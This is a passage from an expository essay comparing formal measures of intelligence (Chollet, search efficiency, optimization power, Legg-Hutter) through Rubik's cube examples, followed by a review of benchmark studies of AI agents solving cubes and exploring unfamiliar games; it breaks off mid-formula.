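In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) bases his definition of intelligence on a similar difference. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could also have been used to learn other things. A machine that plays well need not have this ability, because its builders can program the skill directly or produce it with unlimited training data. For Chollet, intelligence is the process of acquiring skills, and a chess program is a product of that process in the people who wrote it.

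He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. The definition has four terms:

- The *scope* is the range of tasks on which somebody is judging the system.
- *Priors* are what the system already knows, or has built in, before it starts learning.
- *Experience* is what it goes through while learning, such as lessons or practice games.
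- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the finished skill goes beyond what the training material already teaches.

A system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill over the same scope with fewer priors, less experience or a harder generalisation. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, sets out Chollet's formula for the last term:

generalization difficulty = H(*S* | *T*) / H(*S*).

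Here *S* is the shortest program that does the task to the required standard, and *T* is the shortest program that does best on the training material. H(*S*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *S*, and H(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *S* when given *T*. Suppose a full cube-solving method takes 10,000 bits. If the training covers everything except a 500-bit trick, the generalization difficulty is 0.05. If it covers only the first layer and leaves 8,000 bits to discover, the difficulty is 0.8.

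The four cube solvers then come out roughly as follows.

| Solver | Priors about the cube | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | None | A booklet and some hours of practice | Low, because the booklet contains the method | Low for the cube itself |
| David | None | Several weeks with one cube | High | High |
| Scripted program | The whole method | None | None, because it learns nothing | Nothing to measure |
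| Trained program | The possible turns and the solved position | A very large number of simulated turns | High | Probably lower than David's |

Clara's low score looks unfair, given how many students in the experiment by Meinz and colleagues failed to learn the method from good instructions. She scores low because the scope contains only the cube. If the scope is learning many kinds of skills from written instructions, Clara may do very well, while the scripted program still can't learn that way at all. Comparing David with the trained program is harder, because somebody has to decide how many simulated turns count as equal to a week of a person's attention.

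### Objections to measuring acquisition

People usually care more about how skilled someone is than about how fast they acquired the skill. A patient would choose a surgeon with two thousand successful operations over a brilliant beginner. Chollet accepts this. He says performance on a task is the right measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system, but not when the system has to cope with situations its creator didn't plan for, as a household robot does. On this view, a hospital should measure skill when it needs a surgeon this week, and the ability to acquire skill when it chooses trainees.

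It is also hard to separate what a person learns from what they already knew. David had never touched a cube, but he had been handling objects since infancy, and he may have known some mathematics. Meinz and colleagues admitted only students with little or no experience of the cube, but they couldn't equalise the students' other experience. Two of their three tests of fluid intelligence involved imagining how shapes turn or fold, so some of what they measured as general ability may have been spatial skill the students had learned earlier.

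Chollet tries to control for priors with a set of puzzles called ARC, which are meant to need only knowledge that people are born with or acquire soon after. Gurevich describes this *core knowledge* as including a basic sense of number and space, and the ideas that the world consists of separate objects and that some of them pursue goals. The puzzles can limit which priors are useful, but they can't show how much related practice somebody has had.

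Gurevich also shows that the formula for generalization difficulty depends on the programming language used to measure H. If H(*S* | *T*) is 1 and H(*S*) is 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In another language, where every description is a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Choosing one language would remove this problem, but no program can compute H in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. These points rule out an exact score for David, but not the rougher judgement that he had much more to work out than Clara. Gurevich himself thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the formula.

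He also doubts whether everything people mean by intelligence is efficient learning. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked what real phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant finds the everyday concept too broad for any model to match, and prefers to study a narrower ability he calls educability.

### Every method is fixed at some level

Chollet's definition favours systems that produce new skills over systems that merely have them, but the process that produces the skills may be fixed. Korf's search finds a different solution for each scramble but always searches in the same way. DeepCubeA's training changed the network's estimates, but the rule for changing them stayed the same. A programmer could write a program that tries different training rules, but that program would also follow a rule.

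SLIM, a program Lawler describes, shows how a few fixed rules can produce new strategies. It plays tic-tac-toe and begins with a single plan for making a fork, a position with two ways to win at once. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, and the plan is to take corners 1, 9 and 3. In one game SLIM takes 1 and 9, but its opponent takes the centre and then corner 3. SLIM falls back on a general preference for corners and takes 7. This happens to make a fork, though SLIM cannot recognise it. The opponent can block only one of the two lines, so SLIM wins on the other.

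One of SLIM's rules treats any unplanned win as the result of an unnoticed fork. SLIM therefore stores 1, 9, 7 as a new plan and can use it deliberately from then on. Starting from one plan, it can learn five others from five particular games, but its rule for making new plans never changes.

The regress has no natural stopping point at higher levels, but McDermott points out that at the lowest level it ends in a fixed procedure. Any digital computer that runs for a limited time can pass through only finitely many states, so a big enough fixed diagram could show everything it might do. If a computer can model human thinking, the same is true of that model. A fixed procedure somewhere in a system therefore can't be what makes it unintelligent, or no computer could be intelligent, and perhaps no person either.

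The words "fixed" and "flexible" are still useful if we specify the level and period they refer to. During a single solve, Clara's turns vary with the cube while her method stays the same. Over a month, her method may change too. The size of a method also matters. The layer method handles 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions with a few short sequences, while the cube table needs an entry for each position, or at best one for every 48. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that a program must also be of reasonable size to count as intelligent, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

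Daniel Dennett suggested a related requirement to Block, based on Newell and Simon's view that intelligence has to avoid an explosion in the amount of search. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside a system. He also thought the requirement was ambiguous. If a system must avoid the explosion completely, people may fail, and so would Korf's search, which grows about thirteenfold with every extra move. If it only has to delay the explosion for long enough, some lookup tables may pass, as the one for the cube would. Compactness is therefore better treated as a matter of degree than as a strict requirement.

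The remaining difference between following a method and finding one shows most clearly when the method fails. Suppose somebody secretly twists one corner of the cube in place, so that no series of turns can solve it. Clara reaches the last step and repeats R' D' R D until the corner looks right, but the lower layers stay scrambled. She assumes she made a mistake, starts again and gets the same result. The scripted program repeats the method forever unless its programmer added a limit, and the trained program does no better if its learning stopped before the test. David knows that turning the faces can never twist one corner alone, so he takes the corner out and puts it back correctly. After her third failure, Clara may begin to wonder about the corner too.

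## Measuring how far a strategy beats chance

Clara and David each need about a hundred turns to solve a scrambled cube. Random turning takes at least 4 × 10¹⁷ times as many, while the best possible solver needs about 20 turns. How good their performance looks therefore depends on whether we compare it with chance or with the best possible solver. Formal measures of intelligence differ mainly in which of these comparisons they use and in what they count as effort.

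### Search efficiency

Search efficiency, the logarithm that compares an agent with a random walk, comes from Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, a paper for the philosophy journal *Synthese*. They start from Newell and Simon's space of states and operators, and describe a problem by five things. On the cube, these are the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, the 12 possible turns (each at a cost of one), the constraint that nobody may take the cube apart, an evaluation that ranks the solved position above the rest, and a horizon, which is how many turns ahead the solver looks. The agent's search efficiency is then

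*K* = log₁₀(*R* / *A*),

where *R* is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk and *A* is the agent's average cost. The cost can be in turns, seconds or units of energy. The random walk has to obey the same constraints and pay the same costs as the agent, since a handicapped random walk would make any agent look clever. Chance scores 0, and each point means a tenfold saving.

For the cube, *R* is slightly more than 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns. A solver that always finds a shortest solution needs 20.7 turns on average, so its *K* is about 18.3. The hundred-turn method has a *K* of 17.6. Norskog's fixed sequence through every position takes 2.2 × 10¹⁹ turns on average, about half as many as the random walk, so its *K* is 0.3.

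An agent that blindly repeats one sequence almost never reaches the goal, so the average number of turns it needs is infinite. If an observer gives up after some number of turns and uses that number instead, *K* drops below zero once the number passes 4.3 × 10¹⁹ and falls by another point with each tenfold increase. *K* therefore has no lower limit, which agrees with Krakauer's view that turning one face forever is worse than ignorance.

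Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, sets the zero point at brute force instead of chance. Brute force means considering every possible answer, and he defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than that. Norskog's sequence is about as pure a case of brute force as the cube allows, so it would score zero on this scale instead of 0.3. The gap between the two zero points is small because brute force saves only the effort of revisiting old positions. The thief who never tries the same code twice on a silent lock gains the same 0.3 over one who guesses at random.

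By using the word "design", Yampolskiy also credits whoever devised the algorithm, but *K* has no term for who devised it. Clara, David, the scripted program and the trained program all score 17.6. The table of best moves scores higher, at 18.3, although it only involves looking up answers.

*K* also barely distinguishes good solvers from one another. Korf needed large tables and days of computing to get from the hundred-turn method to the shortest solutions, but the improvement adds only 0.7 to a score of 17.6. Nearly all of the score comes from the cube's number of possible positions.

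*K* also gives the highest score on the easiest scramble, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that it automatically adjusts for the difficulty of a task. They reason that a larger space means more steps for the random walk as well as the solver. But a random walk that starts one turn from solved still takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns on average, while a competent solver takes one, so *K* is 19.6. On the hardest scrambles, which need 26 turns, a perfect solver gets only 18.2.

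Changing what we count can even reverse the ranking. Suppose each position a solver considers counts as much as a turn. Korf's program generated an average of 353 billion positions per cube, which lowers its *K* to 8.1. Clara considers few positions besides the one in her hands, so she would still score about 17. The table of best moves scores lowest if the work of building it also counts. Filling it means visiting all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so it scores about 0 if it solves only one cube and about 6 if it solves a million.

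If a search falls into independent stages whose savings multiply, the *K* scores of the stages sum to the total. The thief with a worn lock and a good memory needs 22 tries instead of 10,000, for a *K* of 2.66. With the clicks alone she needs 40 tries, for a *K* of 2.40, and her memory adds 0.26. If we count her memory first, it contributes 0.30 and the clicks add 2.36. The scores depend on the order because the two savings aren't quite independent.

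### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin want to compare amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on a single scale. Sceptics complain that words such as "memory" and "decision" become metaphors when biologists apply them to cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin aim to advance that argument with a number that anyone can calculate and dispute.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. The cell has to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its length. A cell moving at random diffuses at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a travel time of 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient and its *K* is 2.18 to 2.30. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another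 common formula for the random walk halves its travel time and lowers *K* to between 1.88 and 2.00.

Both inputs are somewhat doubtful. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the cell pushes out a foot about 3 micrometres long about every 15 seconds. If each foot moves the cell forward by the foot's full length, the cell takes 500 seconds to travel 100 micrometres instead of 100 seconds, and *K* falls to about 1.5.

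The baseline has the opposite problem because its formula estimates how long an undirected cell takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction. Finding one particular patch of food takes much longer. On an endless flat surface, a random walker is certain to reach the patch eventually, but the average time it takes is infinite. The score therefore depends on the size of the dish, which the model leaves out.

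The second example is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. In water with barium chloride, about 83 percent of the worms lose their heads within three days. By day 37, they have fully regrown heads that tolerate barium. The new heads differ from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 2 percent of the total.

To estimate the cost of a random search, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to find one particular set of ten genes among these 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such sets. The worm has roughly 100,000 stem cells, and each can try a new set every 30 hours, when it divides. Going through all the sets takes 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years. The worm needs 3.2 million seconds, which gives a *K* of about 21. (They once describe this as a ten-billion-fold saving, but their own figures give a factor of more than 10²¹.)

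They call 21 a minimum because more than ten genes probably have to change and because the cells search in parallel. But no experiment has shown that ten genes must change or that only one set works, and the result depends heavily on both assumptions. If changing two genes were enough, the cells could go through all 3.6 million sets in about 45 days, and the worm would barely beat chance, with a *K* of 0.1. With three genes, *K* would be 3.0. If ten genes had to change but a million different sets worked, *K* would be about 15.

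By these figures, a flatworm growing a head is more intelligent than any possible cube solver, but that comparison mostly reflects the size of the space chosen for each. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this general problem. They say that for a small circuit of 10,000 brain cells, the random walk could be over connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of signals, and each choice would change *K*. They consider it a virtue that researchers must state their choice to use the formula. It is a virtue, but because *K* depends on that choice, it is most useful for comparing agents on the same problem with the same baseline.

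*K* also doesn't measure whether the worm found its strategy or already had it. Barium was probably not a regular danger in the worm's past, so the worm is less likely to have a ready-made response to it. But it may have a general response to disturbed cells that happens to work against barium. After 30 days in fresh water, the worm has lost its tolerance, and barium destroys the new head within a day.

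### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure counts the outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Only one of the Rubik's Cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions is solved, so solving it scores log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹), or about 65.2 bits.

The score for an unfinished cube depends on what its owner prefers. If the owner prefers positions with fewer turns to go, a cube left one turn short scores 61.5 bits, because only 13 positions, including the solved one, are at least as good. If the owner cares only whether the cube is solved, the same cube scores 0, because every position is at least as good as an unsolved one.

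On the cube, search efficiency (*K*) is roughly optimization power minus a small correction for the number of turns the solver makes. One point of *K* is 3.32 bits, so the best solver's 18.3 points are 60.9 bits. Its optimization power is 65.2 bits. The difference is about 4.4 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the 20.7 turns it makes.

Optimization power itself doesn't account for the time or resources used. Clara, Norskog's sequence and random turning all score 65.2 bits when they succeed, though Clara takes a few minutes and Norskog's sequence takes hundreds of thousands of years at a million turns a second. Yudkowsky addressed this in a post the next day. According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he proposed that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system.

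If the resources are turns, the best solver gets 3.15 bits per turn, the hundred-turn method 0.65, and Norskog's sequence about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By this measure the best solver is almost five times as good as Clara, compared with 4 percent better by *K*. The best solver is also close to the limit, because each turn is a choice among 12, worth 3.58 bits, and nobody can do much better than 3.58 bits per turn on random scrambles. Dividing by earlier optimization is harder, because it requires quantifying the work of the person who wrote Clara's booklet.

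A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed that a robot seems to become more powerful each time it solves the same puzzle. In a toy version with eight positions, one solution scores 3 bits and two solutions score 6. Dividing by the number of puzzles fixes this but hides another difference. Yudkowsky points out in the same piece that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, whereas the program has to find good moves again in every game. People who see that a short program produced many solutions tend to admire the whole set of solutions no more than the program itself.

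Improbability alone is not a sign of intelligence. Any particular scrambled position of a Rubik's Cube is as improbable as the solved one, so an observer who chooses the goal afterwards can credit a toddler with 65 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to require that attributing a goal to something make its behaviour shorter to describe. Saying that Clara wants solved cubes takes few words and predicts how a thousand scrambles will end, whereas describing the toddler's results this way would take a new goal for every cube.

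Toby, another commenter, objected that the measure gets difficulty wrong. He compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs are acceptable and the score is 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so the score is lower, but writing a song is much harder than printing ten million zeros.

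Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. Somebody who could only submit random strings and hear "yes" or "no" would find it harder than the song. He is right, but he thereby concedes that optimization power measures how hard a task is for a random guesser. Solving the cube likewise scores 65.2 bits whether the solver has to discover everything or already knows a trick.

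Some of these problems come from comparing the result with a random pick. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post, instead compares it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Somebody who leaves a solved cube alone then scores 0 bits instead of 65, which is surely better. But a scrambled cube stays scrambled if nobody touches it, so the default chance of success is zero and anyone who solves the cube gets an infinite score.

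A commenter on the same post argued that choosing the default is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default has to account for how hard goals are to achieve in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to quantify.

### Universal intelligence

*K* and optimization power each apply to one problem at a time. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) wanted a single score for an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also wanted the score to be absolute, unlike an IQ score, which compares a person with a group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) object to scoring machines relative to a group because the group of existing machines keeps changing as technology advances.

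In their framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*C*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent. It is a strategy that gives the probability of each action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
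- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- *C*(*μ*) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one particular computer, the *reference machine*.
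- 2^(−*C*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

Simple environments therefore count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on it too. A person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and continues with 58. Because the weights are unequal, the measure can also rank agents despite the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when all problems count the same.

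A toy case with two environments shows how the sum works. In both, the agent presses a left or a right button eleven times. The first press earns no reward, and each later press earns either 0.1 or nothing. In environment 1, a later press earns 0.1 if it is on the left button. In environment 2, it earns 0.1 if it differs from the press before it. Suppose the shortest program for environment 1 is 3 bits long and the shortest for environment 2 is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32.

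Four agents take the test. One presses at random, one always presses left, and one always presses right. The fourth presses left twice, then keeps pressing left if the second press earned a reward and alternates between left and right if it didn't. In environment 2, it misses only one reward.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Υ with programs of 3 and 5 bits | Υ with programs of 5 and 3 bits |
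|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusts | 1 | 0.9 | 0.153 | 0.144 |

The agent that adjusts scores highest. The agent that always presses left comes close, even though it never looks at its results, because pressing left suits the environment with the greater weight. Legg and Hutter expect a random agent to score lower than any agent that isn't trying to do badly. Here the agent that always presses right scores lower than the random agent even though it isn't trying to do badly, but in the full sum it would gain something from environments that reward pressing right.

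The cube is one of infinitely many environments in Legg and Hutter's measure. If its shortest program had 1,000 bits, its weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so solving it would add almost nothing to the score of a machine that could do nothing else. Deep Blue scores very low for the same reason. A simple program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and takes that action nine times out of ten, does better than chance in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter accept that this program will often lose to specialised machines at the tasks those machines were built for.

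How much speed matters depends on the environment. If solving a cube earns a reward of 1 no matter how long it takes, random turning earns the full reward because it eventually succeeds. If the reward instead shrinks by 1 percent with every turn and disappears after a thousand turns, a 21-turn solution earns 0.81, a hundred-turn solution earns 0.37, and random turning earns practically nothing.

Legg and Hutter considered adding a general preference for early rewards to the formula. They decided against it because different preferences can favour different agents. In their example, one agent acts at random throughout, while another does badly for 100 rounds, performs perfectly until round 5,000 and acts at random after that. The first is better in the short run, the second is better in the medium run, and they are equal in the long run.

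Legg and Hutter acknowledge two serious weaknesses in Υ. Nobody can calculate it, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. It also treats a short program as simple even if the program runs for a billion years. They suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes account of a program's running time as well as its length, which would address the second weakness and make practical tests possible.

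The other weakness is that scores depend on the choice of reference machine, as the last column of the table shows. On a machine where environment 2 has the shorter program, the agent that always presses left scores well below the random agent instead of well above it. A machine deliberately designed to start a game of chess from a single bit would distort scores more, because chess would have a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together could have at most 1/2. Deep Blue would then score almost 1/2 by winning nearly every game, and an agent that was superb at everything except chess couldn't do much better.

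Legg and Hutter propose limiting the size of the reference machine, which should rule out one with a built-in chess game. They expect the remaining choice of machine to make little difference for agents that can cope with many environments. The toy case fits this, since the score of the agent that adjusts hardly changes. Most of the agents that a test for blind repetition needs to distinguish are simpler than the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter concede that the choice could make a significant difference for such agents.

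### Measuring from the best possible result

Υ isn't anchored to chance. An agent that earns no reward anywhere scores 0, a random agent scores somewhat more, and the top of the scale belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined and that no computer can run. Other measures start from the top as well. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, study AI agents that edit software, and measure their waste as

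(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost.

An agent that uses the minimum effort scores 0, and one that uses five times the minimum scores 4. Effort combines the time taken, the amount of text processed, the number of tool uses and the number of files opened. One motivating example is the task of replacing an icon on a web page with another that the page already uses. An agent may take several minutes to do this, rereading files before changing two lines.

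Yin and Feng built a simulation with 121 editing tasks and worked out the lowest-cost way to do each. They then tested a policy that estimates how much of the project matters, tries the smallest plausible edit, and looks further only if a check fails. This policy completed every task at 85 percent lower cost than a policy of reading as much as possible first, which also completed every task. They assumed that every policy can make the edit once it has read enough, so the result concerns wasted reading, not programming skill.

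The same formula gives a very different picture of the cube from the measures anchored to chance.

| Solver on random scrambles | Search efficiency *K* | Optimization power | Waste compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest solutions | 18.3 | 65.2 bits | 0 |
| Hundred-turn method | 17.6 | 65.2 bits | 3.8 |
| Fixed sequence through every position | 0.3 | 65.2 bits | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Random turning | 0 | 65.2 bits, once it succeeds | More than 2 × 10¹⁸ |
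| Repeating one sequence | No lower limit | 0 bits on almost every scramble, if only the solved cube counts | Undefined, because it fails |

The last column clearly separates the hundred-turn method from the shortest solutions, which *K* hardly does. It can also rank excellent solvers. DeepCubeA's solutions waste 0.04, while its *K* differs from a perfect solver's only in the second decimal place. But the formula doesn't measure blind repetition. Yin and Feng apply it only to successful runs and report failures separately, because failing with little effort isn't efficient. Comparing an agent with chance is more useful for deciding whether it has a strategy at all, and comparing it with the minimum is more useful for ranking agents that do.

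The minimum is also an unfair standard for an agent that still has to find its strategy. Whoever calculates which edit takes the least work already knows which file contains the icon, but an agent that doesn't know has to do some work to find out. By this standard, the table of best moves for the cube has no waste, and David's early attempts look like pure waste even though he worked out a whole method from them.

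Often nobody knows the minimum number of moves, as with the 4×4×4 cube. Human performance can then serve as the standard. For example, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games for AI agents, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need.

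## Repetition and search in AI agents

Most AI agents today are language models connected to a program called a *harness*. The model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. The harness can log every action, so researchers can check whether an agent searches, adjusts or repeats itself.

### Searching for a solution on the cube

CubeBench, which Gao and colleagues published in December 2025, gives an agent a scrambled Rubik's cube and commands for turning a face and looking at the result. In each step, the agent writes out its reasoning and a short piece of code, then sees what the code did. It gets 20 steps and 30 minutes, but the code in a single step can turn the cube thousands of times. An agent can therefore work out the right turns by reasoning and make only those, or write a program that searches for them.

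Gao and colleagues used an optimal solver to find how many turns each scramble needs. The short scrambles need one to four turns, and the long ones need 8, 12, 16 or 20. The agent sees the cube in one of four forms: 54 letters giving the colour of each sticker, a picture of the whole cube unfolded, a picture of one face, or a picture of the three faces that meet at one corner. If the picture shows only part of the cube, the agent has to change its viewpoint to see the rest.

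The best model was OpenAI's GPT-5.

| What GPT-5 sees | Short scrambles, no help | Long scrambles, no help | Short scrambles, with a solver | Long scrambles, with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 letters | 75% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Unfolded cube | 20% | 0% | 65% | 70% |
| One face | 40% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| One corner | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without help, no other language model solved more than 20 percent of the short scrambles, and none solved any of the long ones. The percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 scrambles per condition. If so, GPT-5's 75 percent means it solved 15 of 20 cubes, and its true success rate could be anywhere from about 53 to 89 percent.

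GPT-5 made about 86,000 turns of the cube on an average short scramble. According to Gao and colleagues, the more capable agents tended to write systematic searches, such as beam search or iterative deepening, and undid turns that didn't help. Less capable agents often used largely unguided enumeration. The number of turns alone doesn't show which kind of search an agent used, or whether it searched at all. On average, gpt-oss-120b made 116,000 turns and Grok-4 made fewer than four, yet each solved 20 percent of the short scrambles. InternVL-3 averaged 56,000 turns and solved none. A small neural network that had learned the cube by trial and error solved 75 percent, the same as GPT-5, with about five turns.

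GPT-5's searches were also less efficient than a simple exhaustive search. With 12 possible turns, there are 22,620 sequences of one to four turns. A program that tries them all, undoing each turn before it tries the next, needs at most about 45,000 turns and always solves a short scramble. GPT-5 made almost twice as many turns on average and still failed to solve a quarter of the short scrambles.

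At a depth of eight, the simple program would have about 470 million sequences to try. GPT-5 averaged 438,000 turns on the long scrambles, far too few to try them all. A better search could try every sequence of up to four turns from the scramble, do the same from a solved cube, and look for a position reached from both. That takes only about 45,000 sequences.

Gao and colleagues see the zeros as direct evidence that the models can't keep track of a changing cube internally. This may be true of the models that reasoned without searching. It fits GPT-5 less well, because GPT-5 left much of the work to code, which can track the stickers reliably. GPT-5's problem was more that it chose a search that grows too fast. Gao and colleagues also note that it struggled to discard unpromising lines.

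The last two columns of the table show the results for agents that could call an optimal solver. When the agents had to convert what they saw into the solver's format themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 65 percent of the long scrambles from the 54 letters, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 85 percent. All three models reached 100 percent when the tool did the conversion. Some agents worked out the conversion by experimenting with the solver. This is trial and adjustment, but strictly speaking, they learned how to use a strategy for the cube rather than finding the strategy themselves.

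Gao and colleagues also told the agents after each turn how much progress they had made. The three scores they used were the number of stickers in place, the number of finished faces, and an estimate based on a common solving method. None of the scores led to success on a long scramble. On short scrambles, they raised GPT-5's success rate from 5 percent to between 30 and 50 percent when it saw only a corner. When it saw all 54 letters, the count of faces raised its rate from 75 to 85 percent, but the count of stickers lowered it to 65 percent and the estimate lowered it to 50 percent.

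Gao and colleagues suggest that the scores may have conflicted with a search that GPT-5 was already carrying out. That is plausible, since solving a cube often involves passing through positions with fewer stickers in place. But the fall from 15 solved cubes to 10 could also be due to chance, though the rise from 1 to 10 probably isn't.

### Recovering from a wrong move

Anand and Shareghi looked more closely at what models do after a mistake. In one test, the cube starts three moves from solved, counting a half turn as one move, and the model repeatedly chooses among four moves. Once a choice fails to bring the cube closer to solved, the model gets six more choices to solve it.

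Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered in 40 percent of cases, while five open models recovered in 2 to 8 percent or not at all. The figure for Gemini is very uncertain, because Anand and Shareghi report a margin of 12 to 77 percent, which is what two successes in five attempts would give. They also stress that no model recovered with its first choice after the error. This means little, because after a wrong first move the cube is still at least three moves from solved, so no single move could solve it.

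A model needs to tell whether a move helps before it can correct its course. Anand and Shareghi therefore showed the models a cube and a move and asked whether the move would bring the cube closer to solved, take it further away or make no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79 percent of the time when the cube was one move from solved and 62 percent when it was three moves away. The open models did barely better than chance.

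In another test, the models had to choose the one move that would solve a cube, then review their answer without being told whether it was right. Accuracy rose by 11 to 14 percentage points for three Qwen models and by 6 for Llama 4 Scout. It stayed the same for Gemma 3 and fell by 15 for GLM-4.5V, which corrected 6 percent of its wrong answers but changed 67 percent of its right ones.

Even the gains may not come from finding mistakes. After a review, Qwen2.5-VL-7B corrected 36 percent of its wrong answers and kept 35 percent of its right ones. The corresponding figures were 35 and 36 percent for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and 22 percent for both in Gemma 3. For each model, the second answer was about equally likely to be right whether the first was right or wrong, as if the model had answered the question again without using the first answer.

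### Trial and error on a smaller cube

The models in both tests had little chance to practise. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) let language models practise on a 2×2×2 cube and compared them with neural networks that had about 10,000 *parameters* (adjustable numbers). The smallest language models in the study had about 50,000 times as many.

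The small networks began with no knowledge of the cube and learned from rewards in about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The table shows the share of cubes each solver restored.

| Solver | 1 turn from solved | 2 turns | 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network after trial and error | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without practice | 31% | 28% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B without practice | 14% | 4% | 4% |
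| Qwen2.5-3B after its own trial and error | 34% | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after copying the small network | 84% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after copying, then its own trial and error | 100% | 96% | 90% |

(The columns give the number of turns in the scramble, and turns can cancel out.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for language models is the amount of computation that exploring takes. Each move requires computing with billions of parameters, and the model chooses words from a vocabulary of over 30,000 when the task needs only a few commands. On the three-turn scrambles, Qwen2.5-3B took 24 hours of GPU time to learn by trial and error. Copying the small network first and then practising took 9.6 hours and worked far better.

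The small network had practised on the cube for ten minutes at very high speed, while Gemini was seeing it for the first time. There are also fewer than 2,000 sequences of up to three quarter-turns, so even a small network could nearly memorise what to do in each position. On Chollet's definition, which counts practice against a learner, the network's high score isn't evidence of high intelligence.

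Some of what the language model learned did carry over to harder cubes. After training on three-turn scrambles, Qwen2.5-3B solved 58 percent of four-turn scrambles and 45 percent of five-turn ones. The model also surpassed a poor teacher. When Wang and colleagues stopped training the small network early, it solved only 34 percent of the three-turn scrambles. Qwen solved 27 percent after copying that network and 60 percent after further practice of its own.

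Exploration can also be difficult when an agent has only a few tries and has to choose them well. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 10 or 20 chances to probe systems with hidden rules, such as ciphers, circuits and opponents in a game. The models then had to predict what each system would do with new inputs, or beat the opponent. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring over 70 percent on most of the easier systems and around 40 percent on most of the harder ones.

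Yin and colleagues found that all the models had trouble planning their probes and adapting them to what they had learned. Good planning can save many probes. If each letter in a cipher always stands for the same other letter, entering the whole alphabet reveals the entire cipher in one probe, while entering one letter at a time takes 25.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

These studies mostly tested models from 2025, and later models do much better on at least one test of exploration, ARC-AGI-3. This is a set of small games that Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the goal.

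The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for one level of a game as

(*h* / *a*)²,

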